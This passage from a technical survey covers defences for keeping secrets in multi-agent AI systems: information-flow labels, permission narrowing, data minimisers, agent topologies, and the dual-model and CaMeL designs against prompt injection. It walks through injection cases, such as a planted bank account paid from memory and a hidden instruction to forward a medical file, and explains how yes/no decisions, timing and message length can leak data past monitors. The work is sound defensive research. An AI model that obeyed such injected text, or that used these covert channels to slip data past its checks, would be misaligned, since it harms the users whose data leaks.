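2. If adding the field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores the field in memory and shows the planner only a variable name, such as #dates_0. Other fields go into the context as usual.
3. The planner can use the name as an argument when it calls another tool.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the stored contents, checks the labels against the policy, and makes the call if they pass.

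In the hospital, the calendar agent's context begins with the optician's free appointments and the label {calendar, booking}. The dates to avoid arrive with the label {records, calendar}, so FIDES hides them in the variable #dates_0. The agent can still tell the optician about the car park, because the booking agent is allowed to read its context. It can also pass #dates_0 to a tool that picks a suitable appointment. The tool's result depends on both lists, so FIDES labels it {calendar} and stores it in a separate variable. The monitor blocks the agent from sending that variable to the optician. Hiding the dates keeps their label from spreading to unrelated messages, but the hospital still can't send the optician the chosen appointment.

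FIDES has a second mechanism for that. The planner can ask a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read a variable and answer in a format fixed in advance, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES then adds the format to the answer's label, because such a format limits how much information the answer can carry. If the optician offers eight appointments, the choice of one carries at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. A policy could release such a choice and still refuse free text with the same reader set. But the bits add up over repeated questions, and a policy that judges each answer separately will allow them all.

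Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into its context. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
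|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The fall from the first row to the second shows how much label creep reduces task completion. In Slack, the basic agent went from completing nearly every task to one in five. FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where most tools were already allowed to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

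When the team planted prompt injections in the data, 152 succeeded against the basic agent without checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without checks. With checks, none succeeded against any agent. So the checks provide the security, and the variables restore some of the usefulness that the checks take away.

They can't recover all of it, because in some tasks the planner has to see the data before it can decide what to do, as when a user asks it to read a bill and follow the instructions in it. Such tasks made up 5% of the workspace tasks but about 43% of those in banking and Slack, and FIDES deliberately blocks many of them. A planner may also make a decision using only the part of the data it can see. One user asked it to change their password if there was a suspicious transaction. The description of the transaction was hidden in a variable, so the planner judged by the large amount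 and changed the password, which was the right decision in this case.

These tests are limited evidence about need-to-know, for two reasons. The team marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so the labels were as accurate as they could be. FIDES also hid only untrusted data in these runs, not confidential data. Its rules apply equally to a secret such as the treatment dates, but the completion rates show only how resisting prompt injection affects the agent's work, and protecting a secret could affect them quite differently.

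### Dropping the labels that made no difference

The calendar agent may have ten documents in its context and use only two of them. Siddiqui and colleagues try to find out which ones mattered and to keep only their labels. They measure this with perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a model finds a piece of text. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents in its context.
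2. The system picks a more permissive label, removes every document that is too restricted for it, and measures how much more surprising the first answer becomes when the model sees only the remaining documents.
3. If the change is small enough, the system accepts the label and tries a still more permissive one.
4. The model answers the question again with only the documents that are left. The system returns this new answer, with the more permissive label, and discards the old one.

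In symbols, the system accepts the smaller set of documents if

U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, remaining documents) ≤ λ

where U is the negative of the perplexity and λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

The method relies on a guess about influence, which can be wrong, and an attacker may try to mislead it. But because of the last step, a wrong guess doesn't put restricted text behind a permissive label, since the model that wrote the returned answer never saw the documents that the system removed. It makes the answer worse instead. If the system wrongly decides that the dates to avoid made no difference, the calendar agent will choose an appointment without them and may book the patient for a fitting on a treatment day. An attacker can also add distracting material that stops the system from ever finding a more permissive label.

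The last step leaves a smaller leak. The choice of which documents to remove depends on the first answer, which used all of them. Suppose the calendar agent's reply goes out unless the dates to avoid affected it. If no reply comes, the optician learns that the proposed day clashed with something.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, using two sizes of Llama 2, a model from 2023:

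- In an artificial set, each question came with 14 documents about people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Every document had its own label, which gave about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right ones for 86% of the questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used gave the right answer only 13% of the time.
- In a set built from pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, a better label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The smaller model found it in 57% of those cases and the larger one in 39%.
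- In 40 conversations between a user and an agent with search tools, a better label was possible in 20. The method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

The paper's headline figure of more than 85% comes from the last of these sets, which contains 20 conversations. The other two tests gave the method an advantage it would not have in use, because the researchers supplied the correct answer for it to examine instead of having the model write one. The news articles look most like the messy documents of a real office, and on them the method failed in about half of the cases where it could have succeeded.

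It also needs extra calls to the model. With only two labels, such as secret and public, it has to test one smaller set of documents. With reader sets, where each document might have a different list of readers, the number of combinations can double with each added document.

A newer approach, *GIF* (2026), scores how much each passage influenced an answer instead of treating influence as all or nothing. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each passage and measures how much the output probabilities change. A passage that hardly changes them gets a low score, and a policy can require approval above some threshold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends research in this direction because a score contains more information than a label. The threshold would be hard to choose for a secret like the patient's, though, because the secret might change only one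 word of the answer, such as "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and that word may be all the optician needs.

### Planning with the labels in view

FIDES enforces its policy without showing it to the planner. If the planner opens a variable it doesn't need, its context can become untrusted, and the monitor may then refuse the actions that follow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that shows the planner the current label of its context and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and which tools it means to call afterwards.

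Prudentia can also ask the user for help in two ways. It can request approval for a single action that the policy forbids, or it can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs and the planner reads it without endorsement, the planner needs ten approvals, one for each job, whereas one is enough if the user endorses the email first.

Kolluri and colleagues measure success by how rarely an agent has to ask. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair, because a product without labels, such as GitHub Copilot, asks for permission before most consequential actions, and nobody counted those interruptions. They therefore count the approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes, and the share of tasks it completes with none. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

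| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With this model, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES, though it finished more tasks without human approval. With o4-mini the difference in approvals was much larger, with 19.2 for Prudentia and 36.8 for FIDES, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The counts are based on the assumption that a person would have approved every blocked action in a successful task. They exclude failed tasks, in which agents often tried the same forbidden action repeatedly.

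On WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and never asked for approval. Attacks hijacked the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks were all posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

Endorsement concerns trust, and its counterpart for secrets would let the user declare a piece of private data fit for release. Kolluri and colleagues considered this but left it out, because whether a disclosure is proper depends so much on the situation that they would rather have a person approve each message. In the hospital, for example, the same treatment dates may go to the dentist but not the optician. Prudentia's most effective way of reducing the number of approvals is therefore unavailable for secrets. A nurse who has to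 approve every appointment that depends on a medical file will soon approve them without reading, a danger that Kolluri and colleagues also point out.

### Labels that outlast a conversation

A label is of little use if it disappears when an agent saves a note. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent, which has no record that the number came from a stranger, sends the money.

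The SPA system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it is. When a new request arrives, the planner sees only the descriptions and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can include a step that retrieves a stored value, but the planner never sees that value. A retrieved value keeps the label it had when SPA stored it. A checker then works out the label of every result in the plan from the labels of its inputs, and rejects the whole plan if any step would break the policy. If the plan passes, ordinary code carries it out exactly as written. If it fails, SPA abandons the request, because an attacker could otherwise have the planner revise a bad plan until the checker accepted it.

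For the hospital, this means that dates to avoid that were saved in June would still be unreadable to the optician in September. The description of a stored result needs as much care as its value. If the planner describes a result as "chemotherapy dates", every later planner with access to that memory learns the diagnosis without opening the result.

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model from 2026. They also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, where later requests depend on earlier results.

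| Test | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks | Attacks succeeding, no label checks | Attacks succeeding, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With label checks on, later plans retrieved a result they needed 90% of the time when an earlier request had stored it. The security results make a weaker case for labels. Because the planner fixes its plan before it reads any data, only four of 949 attacks succeeded on single requests even without label checks. The checks stopped those four but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. (Two of the attacks counted as successes in the last column were in plans that the checker had already rejected.) Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks exploit memory poorly, so labels may help more against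 an attacker who plants something in one request for use in a later one.

The trust labels caused most of the rejections. The checker rejected about 53% of the runs on single requests, usually because the plan passed data from an outside source to a tool that accepts only trusted input. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to do this. A hospital that used labels only for secrecy would avoid these rejections, but it is unclear how many others it would see, because the tests used both kinds of label together.

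### Secrets that decide what an agent does

The labels described so far follow data as it moves. A secret can also leak when it affects which action an agent takes, which is the kind of implicit flow Denning identified.

Suppose the calendar agent has two standard replies in memory, "Yes, that time is fine" and "Please offer another day", both labelled public. The agent opens the variable with the dates to avoid, compares them with the optician's offer, and sends one of the replies. FIDES checks the label of the outgoing text, which is public, so the message passes. After a dozen offers, the replies have revealed to the optician's agent which days were refused.

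Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They prove a property called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. If two sets of data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, look the same to an observer who can see only the public parts, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also look the same to that observer. Because the definition holds the sequence fixed, it does not cover what an observer learns from seeing which sequence the agent carried out. It also does not cover the timing and length of messages.

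They chose the weaker property because the stronger one, noninterference, would forbid almost any public action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. The same compromise appears in TaintDroid, which tracks private data in phone apps. It is reasonable against an attacker who wants to steal a document, since sending a document through yes-or-no decisions is slow, but less reasonable for the hospital, whose secret is a fortnightly pattern that a dozen decisions can reveal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a small programming language for agents, also warns that an agent's decisions can leak information efficiently where data and instructions are interchangeable.

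SPA does track these decisions. Its checker keeps a running label for the conditions that led to the current step, and combines it with the labels of the data that the step uses. With reader sets, the rule for a step is

readers(step) = readers(conditions) ∩ readers(input 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(input *n*)

In the plan "if the offered day is on the list of dates to avoid, ask for another day, otherwise accept", the condition depends on the list, so both replies get a label that excludes the optician. The checker can label both replies because it has the whole plan, including the branch that will never run. FIDES chooses one step at a time and has only the branch it takes. SPA also accepts or rejects a plan using only the labels, before it reads any dates, so the optician learns nothing about this patient's treatment from a rejection.

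*The LLMbda Calculus* also tracks decisions and proves a probabilistic form of noninterference. The guarantee does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

Under either kind of tracking, the hospital still has to allow an exception before its agents can answer the optician, and it can choose one that reveals little. If the calendar agent answers the optician's offers one at a time, the optician learns something from each refusal. If the agent asks for all the free appointments at once and sends back a single time, then unless none of them is suitable, the exchange looks the same for every patient except for the chosen time. That time depends on the treatment dates, but it is all the optician needs to know.

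## Dividing knowledge and permissions among agents

Label checks apply to information an agent already has. A hospital can avoid many of these checks by deciding beforehand which tools, files and memory each agent gets and whom it can communicate with.

Developers often give an agent a broad set of tools and passwords at the start because its usefulness depends on flexibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply least privilege instead. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital's records agent.

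| Level | What to limit | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | The medical file, read-only; no email or web |
| Calls | Whether this step needs the tool | One lookup for each booking |
| Arguments | Which values the agent may put in the call | This patient's number and the next eight weeks |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Treatment dates, without diagnosis or drug names |
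| Delegation | What the agent may pass to a subagent | Only what that part of the work requires |

### Permissions that only shrink

Orchestrators create subagents while the system is running, so nobody can review every delegation by hand. A common safeguard is to forbid an agent from giving a subagent any permission that it lacks itself. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon that enforces this rule outside the model:

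1. A person writes a grant for the first agent. The grant lists the files, web hosts, correspondents and other resources the agent may use.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. A tool that touches files or the network needs the matching token, and L3M doesn't offer the model any tool whose token is missing.
3. To create a subagent, the agent proposes a grant for it. L3M compares the proposal with the parent's own grant and refuses it if any part is wider. It does not trim the request to fit.
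4. The parent also lends the subagent part of its budget of model calls, and gets the loan back when the subagent retires.

A prompt injection can therefore change the actions a model requests but not the actions it is permitted to take. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that permissions narrow in this way each time an agent delegates. The guarantee for the whole tree of agents allows for the branches and mailboxes that each parent adds, but it does not cover cases where a person later expands the permissions granted to an agent.

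L3M also uses permissions to control which agents an agent can message. By default, an agent can write to its ancestors and descendants but not its siblings. If the orchestrator created both the records agent and the calendar agent, those two could not exchange messages unless a grant allowed it.

Shrinking permissions can conflict with need-to-know, however. The orchestrator can pass on only the permissions it has, so to create the records agent it must be able to read the medical file itself. L3M also lets a parent read the logs of all its descendants. The orchestrator would therefore have two ways to find the treatment dates, although it needs only an appointment time. To prevent this, a person could start the records agent separately, with its own grant, and allow it to exchange mail with the orchestrator.

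Eisenach and colleagues also warn that limiting an agent's authority does not guarantee secrecy. An agent that may read a secret key and publish a file can publish the key without exceeding its permissions.

Tight permissions can also greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In a test of L3M, Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. L3M scored 41.7% when the model had a shell, which runs general commands, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach was limited by a token. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, scored 59.5%, although L3M had not yet been tuned. The experiment measured the effect of restricting actions, and withholding information could reduce scores by more or less.

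In a company with hundreds of agents, checking every delegation with a central server would be slow. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use tokens called macaroons, which any agent can restrict further without contacting the server. Each new restriction changes the token's signature:

sig₀ = H(server's secret, request number)

sig₁ = H(sig₀, "projects only")

sig₂ = H(sig₁, "read only")

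H is a one-way function, so an agent holding sig₁ can compute sig₂, but an agent that receives only sig₂ can't recover sig₁ and remove the "read only" restriction. The server knows the secret, so it can recompute the chain to check that nobody has altered it.

The system must still decide how many privileges the first token should grant. CAPMAS compares the meaning of the user's request with descriptions of all the available privileges and grants a limited number of the closest matches. In tests with over 3,100 possible operations, it found every necessary privilege for more than 90% of requests, so up to one request in ten would start without something it needed. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary privileges that agents would have had with the user's full access. However, a privilege can match a request closely without being needed. For example, a request for a glasses fitting "not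 the day after my chemo" resembles the description of the cancer records, whether or not the agent handling it should see them.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the records agent may write to shared memory, and the orchestrator may read that memory and send messages to the optician. Neither agent alone can pass the treatment dates from the medical file to the optician, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes searching for such combinations across all of an organization's agents before they start work. The system in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) checks for them during a session. It compares each request with earlier actions and refuses any that would complete a forbidden combination. On the AgentDojo benchmark, its usefulness score was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower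 in another.

### Trimming what each worker receives

An agent also receives information it didn't request, in the brief from whoever delegates the task. In AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, a long-lived agent creates a temporary worker for each task, and a filter called the data minimizer sits between the two. If the patient asks for a fitting "not the day after my chemo", the minimizer could give the worker a list of acceptable dates and leave out the reason. The worker has to ask the minimizer for anything more. If releasing the data seems unnecessary, the minimizer can withhold it until the user justifies the release.

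A firewall checks everything the worker exchanges with outside services against fixed formats and rules, and a response filter checks the worker's final answer before the long-lived agent reads it. Deleting the worker after the task also removes any malicious instructions it has picked up.

The minimizer is itself a language model following a prompt. It has to see the private information to trim it, and it can misjudge what the worker needs. Zhang and colleagues adjust the prompt by trial and error, keeping the versions that best balance task success against privacy.

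They tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four settings, and includes a simpler defence that removes every tool the task doesn't seem to need.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Removing unneeded tools | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

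(The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate with no defence, but in its table that figure is the average for tasks completed under attack.)

AgentSandbox stopped most attacks while barely reducing performance on ordinary work, whereas removing whole tools reduced it by about 13 percentage points. But the test counted successful prompt injections, not private facts that workers received without needing them. A worker that received a patient's entire medical file would still get a perfect security score if it resisted every attack.

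Giving a subagent less context can improve its performance. *AOrchestra* (2026) compares three ways of briefing subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, and those that inherited the whole conversation had to deal with irrelevant material. Subagents scored highest when the orchestrator selected which parts to pass on, although it selected for relevance rather than secrecy.

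Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and for each person the agent serves. Developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, so a model with two patients' details in its context cannot reliably track which patient may see what.

A filter also needs to account for who will receive the message. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, built one that checks each message for protected values and disguises or removes those the recipient isn't permitted to have. They compared it with a filter that removes every protected value it finds.

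| Filter | Unauthorized disclosures remaining | Authorized disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | not applicable |
| Removes every value it finds | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Checks the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient preserved far more of the information agents were entitled to, with almost the same protection. Detection failures accounted for 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. The filter can only check values it recognizes, so any paraphrase it fails to detect gets through.

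### A private agent and a public researcher

Sometimes one job requires both secret data and access to the internet. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of a software project with private source code that needs ideas from recent research. A single agent with the code and a web connection could leak the code in any search, so they divide the job between a private agent, which can read the project but has no network access, and a researcher, which can search a few indexes of papers but can't read the project. The two communicate only by mail. The private agent might ask for recent advances in adaptive gradient methods (a family of techniques for training models), and the researcher would find papers and mail back a summary.

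The researcher may send thousands of search requests, but all it knows about the code comes from the private agent's mail. This limits how much its searches can reveal. Let

- *S* be the private source code,
- *M* be everything the private agent mails to the researcher,
- *E* be everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and
- *Z* be the public information both sides can use.

The mutual information I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) is the number of bits that *E* reveals about *S* to someone who already knows *Z*. The bound follows in three steps:

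1. Since the researcher can't read the code, *E* depends on *S* only through *M*. Processing a message can't add information about where it came from, a result known as the data-processing inequality. So *E* reveals no more about *S* than *M* does.
2. *M* can't reveal more than its entropy, H(*M* | *Z*), which measures how uncertain its contents are to someone who knows only the public information.
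3. If *M* is always exactly *k* bytes long, it has 256ᵏ = 2⁸ᵏ possible values, and its entropy is at most 8*k* bits.

Together these give

I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ H(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

The bound makes no assumption about how the models behave. Even if an attacker hijacked both of them, the researcher could not reveal more than the mail had told it. But the bound does depend on the mail being the only link between the two agents, and that requires several conditions:

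- The private agent must pad its mail to a fixed length. Otherwise it could signal one fact with a short message and another with a long one.
- The timing and number of messages must not depend on the secret. A message sent at noon could mean something different from one sent at one o'clock. If there are several messages, *k* is their total length.
- The agents must not share files or anything else that one can change and the other can observe.

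L3M does not enforce these conditions. Its permissions deny the researcher access to the code and the private agent access to the network, but don't rule out signals through timing or length. Eisenach and colleagues have designed a budget for the information that passes between agents but have not yet implemented it.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound protects large secrets better than small ones. A 200-byte message can carry at most 200 × 8 = 1,600 bits. A 10-megabyte code base contains 80 million bits, so the message could reveal no more than 0.002% of it. That is good protection against someone trying to copy the code, but a whole password could fit in the message.

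A medical secret can be much smaller. Picking one diagnosis out of 70,000 takes log₂ 70,000 ≈ 16.1 bits, so a 200-byte message has room for about 99 diagnoses. The date of a fortnightly treatment is one of 14 possibilities, which takes less than four bits. The private agent can also reveal such a secret without using a code. The question "Can a patient on cisplatin be fitted for contact lenses?" takes 56 bytes and mentions a chemotherapy drug. If the hospital's records agent sent that question to a researcher, the message would satisfy the bound but disclose the protected fact.

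Small secrets require much smaller messages. In the proposed information budget, the public agent can prepare a list of *N* options, and the private agent replies with the number of its choice. Like an answer from a fixed list in FIDES, this reply carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The same bound limits influence in the other direction when a quarantined reader must answer from a fixed list.

### Which agents should talk to each other

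The private agent and the researcher communicate over a single link. With more agents, the designer must choose which pairs can communicate, which affects how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much a good layout can reduce label creep, the build-up of restrictions as agents handle labelled data. They simulated abstract agents and tool calls, without a language model.

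Each simulated task was a random set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulator assigned the calls to agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent became sensitive when it made one of these calls or handled information from a sensitive agent, even if it was only passing a message along. It then stayed sensitive for the rest of the task, because the simulator had no declassification. Gregory and colleagues measured the harm as

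utility loss = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls

where the top line includes every call that introduced a sensitive label or that a sensitive agent made. A strict policy might block any of these calls, so the measure stands in for lost work. The simulator did not check whether agents finished their tasks.

The researchers compared ten layouts:

- In a mesh, every agent can talk directly to every other.
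- In a star, all messages pass through an added orchestrator.
- In a ring, each agent has two neighbours.
- In a hierarchy, the working agents report to two managers, who report to a supervisor.
- Five random layouts had different numbers of links.
- An ideal layout, different for each task, linked two agents only if one needed a result from the other.

In the main comparison, five working agents carried out 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each. Varying the order of the calls gave 10 million runs per layout. With four sensitive calls, utility loss was about five percentage points higher in the star than in the ideal layout, four higher in the hierarchy and three higher in the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal because each message goes straight to the agent that needs it. In a star, every message goes through the orchestrator, and once the orchestrator has relayed one sensitive result,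 it adds a sensitive label to everything it relays afterwards.

Density is the number of links as a share of all possible links. Among the nine fixed layouts, denser ones nearly always lost less utility, with a rank correlation between density and utility loss as strong as −0.96. Utility loss also tended to rise with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. These results come from only nine layouts and a simulator whose rules make every relay spread labels, so they don't show how strong the effect would be with real models.

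Using more agents also helped, because separate contexts keep labels from spreading. Utility loss fell in every layout as the number of working agents rose from 5 to 20. The disadvantage is that more agents create more links to monitor. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues found that a random layout could perform nearly as well as a mesh with about 70% fewer links, when each possible link had a 30% chance of being included.

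Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered utility loss in every layout. In the hospital, one records agent with access to the medical file, the prescriptions and the test results would be better than three agents with one each, because the labels would stay in one context more of the time. But the gap between the ideal layout and the others widened, because the ideal layout benefited most from the grouping. Grouping also gives one agent more to disclose if an attacker hijacks it.

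No layout removed label creep. Even when every link matched the needs of the task, some calls depended on sensitive results, and the labels on those results spread to later steps. Longer tasks made this worse. In a separate test with one sensitive call, utility loss in the less direct layouts moved further from the ideal as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification.

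Experiments with real models suggest that not every agent should be able to talk to every other, contrary to what the results above might imply. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document full of personal details. Over ten rounds of conversation, another agent tried to extract them by pretending to need them for a shared task. With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker obtained 25.3% of the details in a mesh, where all agents are connected, and 13.0% in a chain. The distance between the two agents mattered even more. In some arrangements with the document holder at the end of the chain, an attacker next to it obtained 21.8% of the details and one at the far end only 1.3%. GPT-4o leaked less than 6% in every layout, and the differences between layouts were smaller and less regular.

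The two findings are compatible. In the simulation, an extra link can only shorten a route, since agents send nothing that the task doesn't require. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents sent their replies to all their neighbours in every round, so each extra link was another chance to leak. A designer can get short routes and fewer chances to leak by linking agents directly only where the task requires it. This is the ideal layout from the simulation, which had fewer links than the mesh and did as well. The layout changes with every task, though, so somebody has to work out the links each time.

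A diagram of the links between agents may also be a poor guide to what they receive. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios adapted from *AgentLeak* in several layouts, using the model Qwen3-32B and the framework LangGraph. In every layout, at least one unauthorized disclosure occurred in 61% to 63% of scenarios. But in the attack-free runs with seven agents, a secret reached an agent outside the original pair in 35.3% of runs in a star, 44.1% in a mesh and 49.9% in a hierarchy.

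When they repeated the hierarchy test with another framework, AutoGen, the figure fell to 24.7%. The difference was greatest when a secret had to pass through at least one other agent to reach any of the added ones. In those runs, the secret reached an added agent 60.3% of the time with LangGraph and 2.8% with AutoGen. This is probably because LangGraph keeps information in a shared state that later agents can read, while AutoGen relies on each agent to repeat it in a new message. But AutoGen had the highest overall leakage rate of eight frameworks in a separate test, so it is not safer in general. If the hospital uses the orchestrator to separate the records agent from the booking agent, it needs to check that the framework doesn't give all three a shared state.

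## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Agents with separate permissions still have to read each other's messages, and any message may contain a prompt injection. The dual-model pattern limits the damage by having one model read and another act. Willison (2023) proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* so that an assistant could handle a stranger's email without obeying instructions hidden in it.

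### Two models and a controller

In this pattern, a planner takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them and stores outside text in opaque variables, meaning that the planner receives their names but not their contents.

Suppose the optician's booking agent has sent a list of free appointments in which someone has hidden an instruction to forward the patient's medical file. The patient asks the orchestrator which appointments the optician has offered.

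1. The controller passes the patient's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the optician's latest message, to be stored as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the message, stores it, and tells the planner only that it has done so.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the message, runs the quarantined model, and stores the summary as $VAR2.
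6. The planner asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the patient.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The instruction may still corrupt the summary, so the controller must never pass the summary to the planner. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

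Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the planner defeats it. It also assumes whatever the user types is safe, but a corrupted summary could persuade the user to copy private details into an attacker's website.

### A planner that writes a program

Opaque variables stop an injection from choosing the planner's actions, but they don't stop it from changing the values those actions use. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address, and the planner will send the document there.

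Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. To accept an appointment by email, it might write:

```
message = get_last_email()
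address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the optician's address", message)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Thursday at ten is fine.")
```

An interpreter outside the models runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. It tags each value with what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Here the address came from an email that a stranger could have written, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at the last line and asks the user.

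The planner receives only the user's request, so the company that runs the planner never sees what the tools return. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. A hospital could therefore use a powerful cloud model to plan while keeping the medical file on its own machines.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but in independent tests it completed fewer tasks than the more favourable accounts suggest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues found that on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.5% to zero but halved the share of tasks completed, from 61.9% to 30.9%. They had reduced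 the planner's retries from ten to three to save computing time, but they put the original paper's completion rate at only about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, with none of 629 attacks succeeding and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed.

The separation reduces performance because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data. It must know in advance what each tool's output will look like and plan for whatever the output might contain. This is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out every contingency beforehand, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without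 the restriction.

CaMeL reduces task success less when the planning model is stronger. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four subagents. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

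However, these figures come from running CaMeL without policies on who may receive which data, which a hospital would need if it wanted CaMeL to keep secrets. They measure only the effect of keeping outside text away from the planner. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking, reports that switching on the policy checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking setting.

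The absence of successful attacks is also weaker evidence for CaMeL than it looks, because newer models resist the benchmark's attacks without it. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. They warn that other testers have broken every frontier model with attacks tailored to that model. The better argument for CaMeL is that its planner never reads the injected text, no matter how clever the text is.

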